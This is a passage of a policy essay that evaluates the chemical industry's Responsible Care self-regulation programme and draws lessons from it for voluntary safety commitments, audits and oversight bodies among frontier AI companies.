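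After adjustment, Li and colleagues estimated that certification raised the chance of an accident by 0.09 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.27 points. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.6. Members' average accident rate in this sample was 0.81%, so certification might have halved their accidents without the study detecting it.

Single-year results don't help show whether certification reduced accidents. The estimate for 2009 shows a significant reduction because members had no serious accidents that year, but they also had none in 2004, before certification became compulsory. Members had three or four in a typical year, so an occasional year with none is to be expected.

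### Why the audits made no visible difference

Li and colleagues think safety was already in every firm's interest, so auditors had little to add. This could explain the accident result but not the emissions result. If firms had neglected pollution because cleaning up was unprofitable, outside pressure should have had more scope to reduce emissions.

A better explanation for the emissions results is that auditors checked management systems. To get certified, a firm had to show that it set goals, carried out plans, measured progress and made corrections, but it did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. A plant could therefore be certified even if its emissions hardly changed from year to year.

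Auditors may also have been lenient, because companies chose and paid them, and an auditor who fails clients risks losing their business. But neither study compares strict auditors with lax ones, so the size of this problem at Responsible Care firms is unknown.

The rule's phase-in would also have hidden some of its effect. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, yet the 2014 accident study counts all their plants as certified from 2005. Auditors visited only a sample of a large firm's sites, so they never went to many of the plants counted as certified. More than half of the members had already been through the older peer review, so the studies measure what certification added to that review rather than how audited firms compare with firms that nobody had ever checked.

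Li and colleagues also lacked a membership list for 2002 to 2004. They report that the American Chemistry Council refused to supply one despite repeated calls and emails, so they assumed that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout. The error is probably small, but the refusal fits poorly with a programme that had adopted outside audits partly to win public trust.

The evidence on accidents is too weak to show whether certification worked. The emissions result is more informative because plants report releases every year, while most never have a serious accident. Auditing paperwork and procedures does not seem to have made members' plants noticeably cleaner.

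### What members gained

The programme did bring its members some benefits. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied the shared reputation that had worried the industry after Bhopal. They used newspaper reports from 1980 to 2000 to identify 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. They measured how far the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations departed from what the market's movements would predict over the five days after each accident.

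An average accident injured three or four employees, and the firm responsible lost about 1.4% of its value. If an employee died, it lost a further 2.6%. Before Bhopal, other firms in the same line of business lost about 0.3% of their value after an average accident. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care they lost about 1.1%, and from 1990 onwards their loss was negligible.

The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. The later fall is based on much more data, but other things also changed around 1990. For example, investors might have begun to forget Bhopal. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and it made no significant difference.

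Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member did. After 1990 that extra loss disappeared. Once the model accounts for this change, there is no longer significant evidence that the programme benefited the industry in any other way.

Barnett and King attribute the change to communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and improved the industry's emergency response centre, so an accident at a member's plant may have been less of a shock. One city manager said a visit to an Exxon plant had removed old fears about it.

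Members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members. When an accident at a member's plant caused less alarm, every chemical firm gained, including firms that had paid nothing towards the programme. This is the free-rider problem again, because the industry had good reason to want Responsible Care, but an individual firm could get this benefit without joining.

We cannot tell from share prices whether investors were right to be calmer. If the programme did make serious accidents rarer, one accident was less of a warning about the next. But tours and advertising alone could also have calmed investors. King, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, argues that self-regulation will fulfil its potential only if outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. In the 1990s, investors had no independent audits they could use to judge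 whether a programme was effective.

OSHA also seems to have treated members more gently. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that OSHA carried out fewer planned inspections of members than of non-members, and may have been more lenient in those it did carry out. They focused on planned inspections because a plant's current performance does not trigger them, whereas other inspections may follow an accident or a complaint. Overall, members were no less likely than non-members to be inspected.

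This may be a sensible use of inspectors' time if members are safer. But government inspections seemed to help in the 2014 accident study, which found no detectable effect of certification. Each OSHA inspection of a plant two to five years earlier was associated with a 0.6-percentage-point lower chance of an accident. That is almost as large as the average accident rate and probably overstates the benefit. Accidents prompt inspections, and most plants that have had an accident will not have another soon, whatever the inspectors do. If even a small part of the effect is real, however, fewer planned inspections could leave members' workers less safe.

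## What the case says about AI companies' commitments

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, have made safety promises to governments since 2023. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight pledges to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made further commitments, mainly about safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Each company writes its own framework, often called a frontier safety policy, and can rewrite it.

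Three more agreements followed in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In early December, LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles".

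### How companies scored on the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House pledges. It broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for each item where it found supporting evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

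A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report publicly. Companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eleven scored zero, but some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Other scores are probably too high. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated sound and images, although half of the 16 made no models that produce either.

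Some pledges were also vague enough to satisfy with little effort. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A chemical firm could similarly satisfy the pollution prevention code by using less office paper.

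A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues had no scores for companies outside the pledges, and none from before July 2023. They suspect that the first signatories did better than later ones because their business practices already fitted what they promised. If so, the gap reflects selection bias and isn't evidence that signing changed anything. The scores are closer to the chemical association's annual self-grades than to the studies of emissions, although grading by outsiders is a clear improvement.

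Companies can also withdraw a promise. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new model releases, saying that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This reasoning closely resembles Gunningham's assurance problem, in which a firm will do its share only if it trusts the others to do theirs. The explanation also flatters the company, so it deserves some caution. Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety testing before release.

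### Von Knebel's lessons for AI standards

Few people writing about AI policy seem to discuss Responsible Care in detail. Von Knebel does, and draws several lessons for AI standards, but the evidence from the chemical industry supports some of them better than others.

One argument is that weak standards can be acceptable at first because an industry can tighten them later. The chemical association did tighten Responsible Care, but it took about 15 years to require outside audits, and these had no detectable effect on emissions. AI companies have moved faster on paper, since the White House accord of September 2026 already includes outside audits, but it is unclear whether those audits will achieve more.

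Von Knebel's warning that standards go stale has stronger support. The case study quotes an admission that the association "let Responsible Care go stale" in the late 1990s, and advice to re-evaluate such a programme every five to seven years. By 2000 the law had caught up with most of the programme. A review every five to seven years would be much too slow for AI. The July 2023 pledges covered only models more powerful than the best then available (their examples included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2), and on that schedule they would not be reviewed until 2028 at the earliest.

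Von Knebel also argues that broad membership matters less in AI than it did in chemicals, because a few companies hold most of the power. Standard-setters should therefore concentrate on those companies, and a particularly responsible company should lead and pass its norms on to the rest. Starting with a few companies makes sense because, as King and Lenox note, collective action is easier in small groups, where one or two members may gain so much from a better shared reputation that they will contribute more than their share. They think DuPont was in this position.

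Less evidence supports the hope that good norms will spread from a leader. Dow and Union Carbide championed Responsible Care and large firms taught small ones, yet members cut their toxic releases no faster than non-members. Anthropic's retreat suggests that the more careful company can instead adjust to its competitors.

The last of these lessons is that weak standards may give a false sense of security. Something like this may have happened with Responsible Care. Investors became calmer about chemical accidents after 1990, and OSHA carried out fewer planned inspections of members, although the evidence that members were safer was weak. Von Knebel suspects that weak early standards are less of a concern in AI because public perception matters less there, but that now looks doubtful. The White House meeting that produced the September accord was meant to address Americans' fears about AI,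 according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An agreement with that purpose could succeed by calming people, even if it made no model safer.

### Too few companies and no public record

The first study of Responsible Care compared about 160 members with more than a thousand other firms. Nobody can do the same for frontier AI, where Thomas expects a self-regulatory body would have perhaps a dozen members. Most of the leading companies have signed several of the agreements, and nearly all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety. In April 2026 Thomas named xAI as the only major developer outside it. If xAI had more or fewer safety incidents than the others, researchers with only one non-member to study could not tell whether the difference came from membership or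 from the company's age, staff or products.

Adverse selection does not seem to have shaped the Forum's membership. Its six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies, whereas Responsible Care's members polluted more than expected for their size. But companies earn points in the AI study for publishing documents, which large companies with policy staff can do a lot of, and the scores don't measure how dangerous a company's models are.

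This lack of a measure is probably the most serious difference between the two cases. King and Lenox, who had the Toxics Release Inventory, warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. Frontier AI has no comparable public record, and it is not obvious what one would measure. Researchers could weight chemicals by toxicity, but they have no agreed unit for the danger of a model that could help someone plan a cyberattack.

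The Paris Call could help a little. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). If they do, outsiders will be able to compare the companies' results. But unlike the law behind the inventory, the Paris Call places no duty on companies that stayed out, such as Google and Meta.

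### Who sets the targets, and which precautions pay

Chemical firms chose their own targets under Responsible Care, and AI companies largely do the same in their safety frameworks. Stanciuc points out that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk. Developers who signed it agreed to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The Paris Call goes further than Responsible Care in one respect, because its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The effect of that commitment will depend on which standards the authorities adopt.

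Under the White House accord, each company will adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. These audits are much like the chemical industry's certification, which a plant could pass without cutting its emissions. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company had followed its own procedure for approving a dangerous model, even if the procedure was too permissive. For the AI audits to work better than the chemical industry's, someone other than the company would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

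Companies need less outside pressure to take precautions that save or earn them money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used this idea to explain why Responsible Care might have reduced accidents but not pollution. AI companies have a financial reason to guard model weights, which are their most valuable property, and to prevent chatbots from giving dangerous advice, which can lead to lawsuits. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study published information about their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models.

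AI companies have much less incentive to hold back a finished model for months of extra testing than to improve security and routine reliability. A company that delays loses customers to faster rivals and may lose the investors it needs to pay for its next model, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If AI follows the chemical pattern, voluntary commitments will do more to improve security and reliability than to get companies to delay releases.

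Liability could change this calculation. Von Knebel reports that some insurers offered chemical firms discounts of up to 30% on environmental liability cover, depending on how far they had implemented Responsible Care, and suggests that liability might be particularly effective for AI. Thomas is more sceptical because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the prospect of being sued after a catastrophe gives it too little reason to prevent one. Liability therefore seems more promising for common, moderate harms than for the extreme ones that worry many AI researchers.

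### Who could punish a broken promise

The White House pledges of 2023 had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. The 2026 accord may get one, since Trump said that he would name someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would also watch over it. He also called the accord "morally binding". The chemical association's velvet glove approach relied on roughly the same kind of obligation, and its results were disappointing.

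Game theory gives a similar reason for doubt. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can choose whether to pledge to act safely. In the model, punishing only those who break a pledge leads to better outcomes for society than punishing everyone who takes risks, which can hold back useful innovation. This is true whether other developers or an institution does the punishing. But the pledge works because developers are punished for breaking it, and in practice somebody also has to find out who broke it.

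Antitrust law is an obstacle to joint penalties among AI companies, as it was for the chemical association. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) calls it "the central limiting doctrine" for self-regulation in AI. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Even if the case fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joint penalties.

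King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied both programmes and judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute also dealt with fewer companies than the chemical association did, and regulation had reduced competition between them.

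Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they compete fiercely. It is also hard to know how much credit the institute deserves, because a strict regulator might have made the plants safer without it. Still, the comparison suggests that peer pressure works better when a regulator is ready to act on what the peers find.

King and Lenox conclude from this contrast that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have no competitive reason to punish a rival or spare a friend, but they can judge a firm only if they can investigate it. King and Lenox suggest that regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups could do this. The chemical industry's audit record weakens the case for certifiers, at least where firms choose their own.

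Thomas proposes a body with power over its members, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would require large AI developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would write binding rules that a new federal agency could overrule. For example, if a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further safety tests before release. A company that skipped them could be fined or have to suspend the model. The law would also protect this co-operation from antitrust claims.

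Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, objects that such power would not stay in private hands for long. The Constitution limits how much coercive authority Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The more supervision the government added to satisfy the courts, the more an AI body would lose the speed meant to justify it. Frazier would rather have several specialised evaluation bodies, each answering to an existing agency, and let the government make decisions such as whether to block a release.

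Neither Thomas nor Frazier discusses Responsible Care, although it bears on both proposals. A chemical firm that left the association could go on making chemicals, whereas most brokers cannot do business outside FINRA. This is a good reason to think compulsory membership would give an AI body more influence than the chemical association had, but no study of the chemical industry tested this. The association's failure to expel any member supports Frazier's view that the harshest penalties should not depend on an industry body.

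### Voluntary codes as drafts for law

Even a code that changes little by itself may make later regulation easier to write. The best example from the chemical industry is the Security Code, which the association added after the 2001 attacks. Members had to sort their sites into four risk tiers, assess each site's vulnerability to attack, and then improve its security. The federal government later introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which von Knebel describes as heavily influenced by the code. The government adopted the tiers, the vulnerability assessments and much of the order of the steps.

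The government copied only part of the Security Code. The code relied on outsiders such as firefighters, police or insurance auditors to verify the work, while CFATS used government inspectors. Von Knebel also thinks some of the code's recommendations may have been weaker on safety than the federal rules. The industry supplied a workable design, and the government added stricter requirements and inspectors to enforce them.

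AI commitments could develop in the same way. The companies that signed the 2023 pledges said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the 2026 accord also leaves open turning its steps into law "over time". But a voluntary agreement can also delay legislation, as the chemical industry hoped Responsible Care would. A government that wants to use voluntary commitments as a draft for a future law would do well to set a date for writing that law.

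Laws can lapse too. Congress let the authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expire in July 2023, so the government could no longer enforce them. Members of the American Chemistry Council still had to follow its Security Code, but other companies did not.
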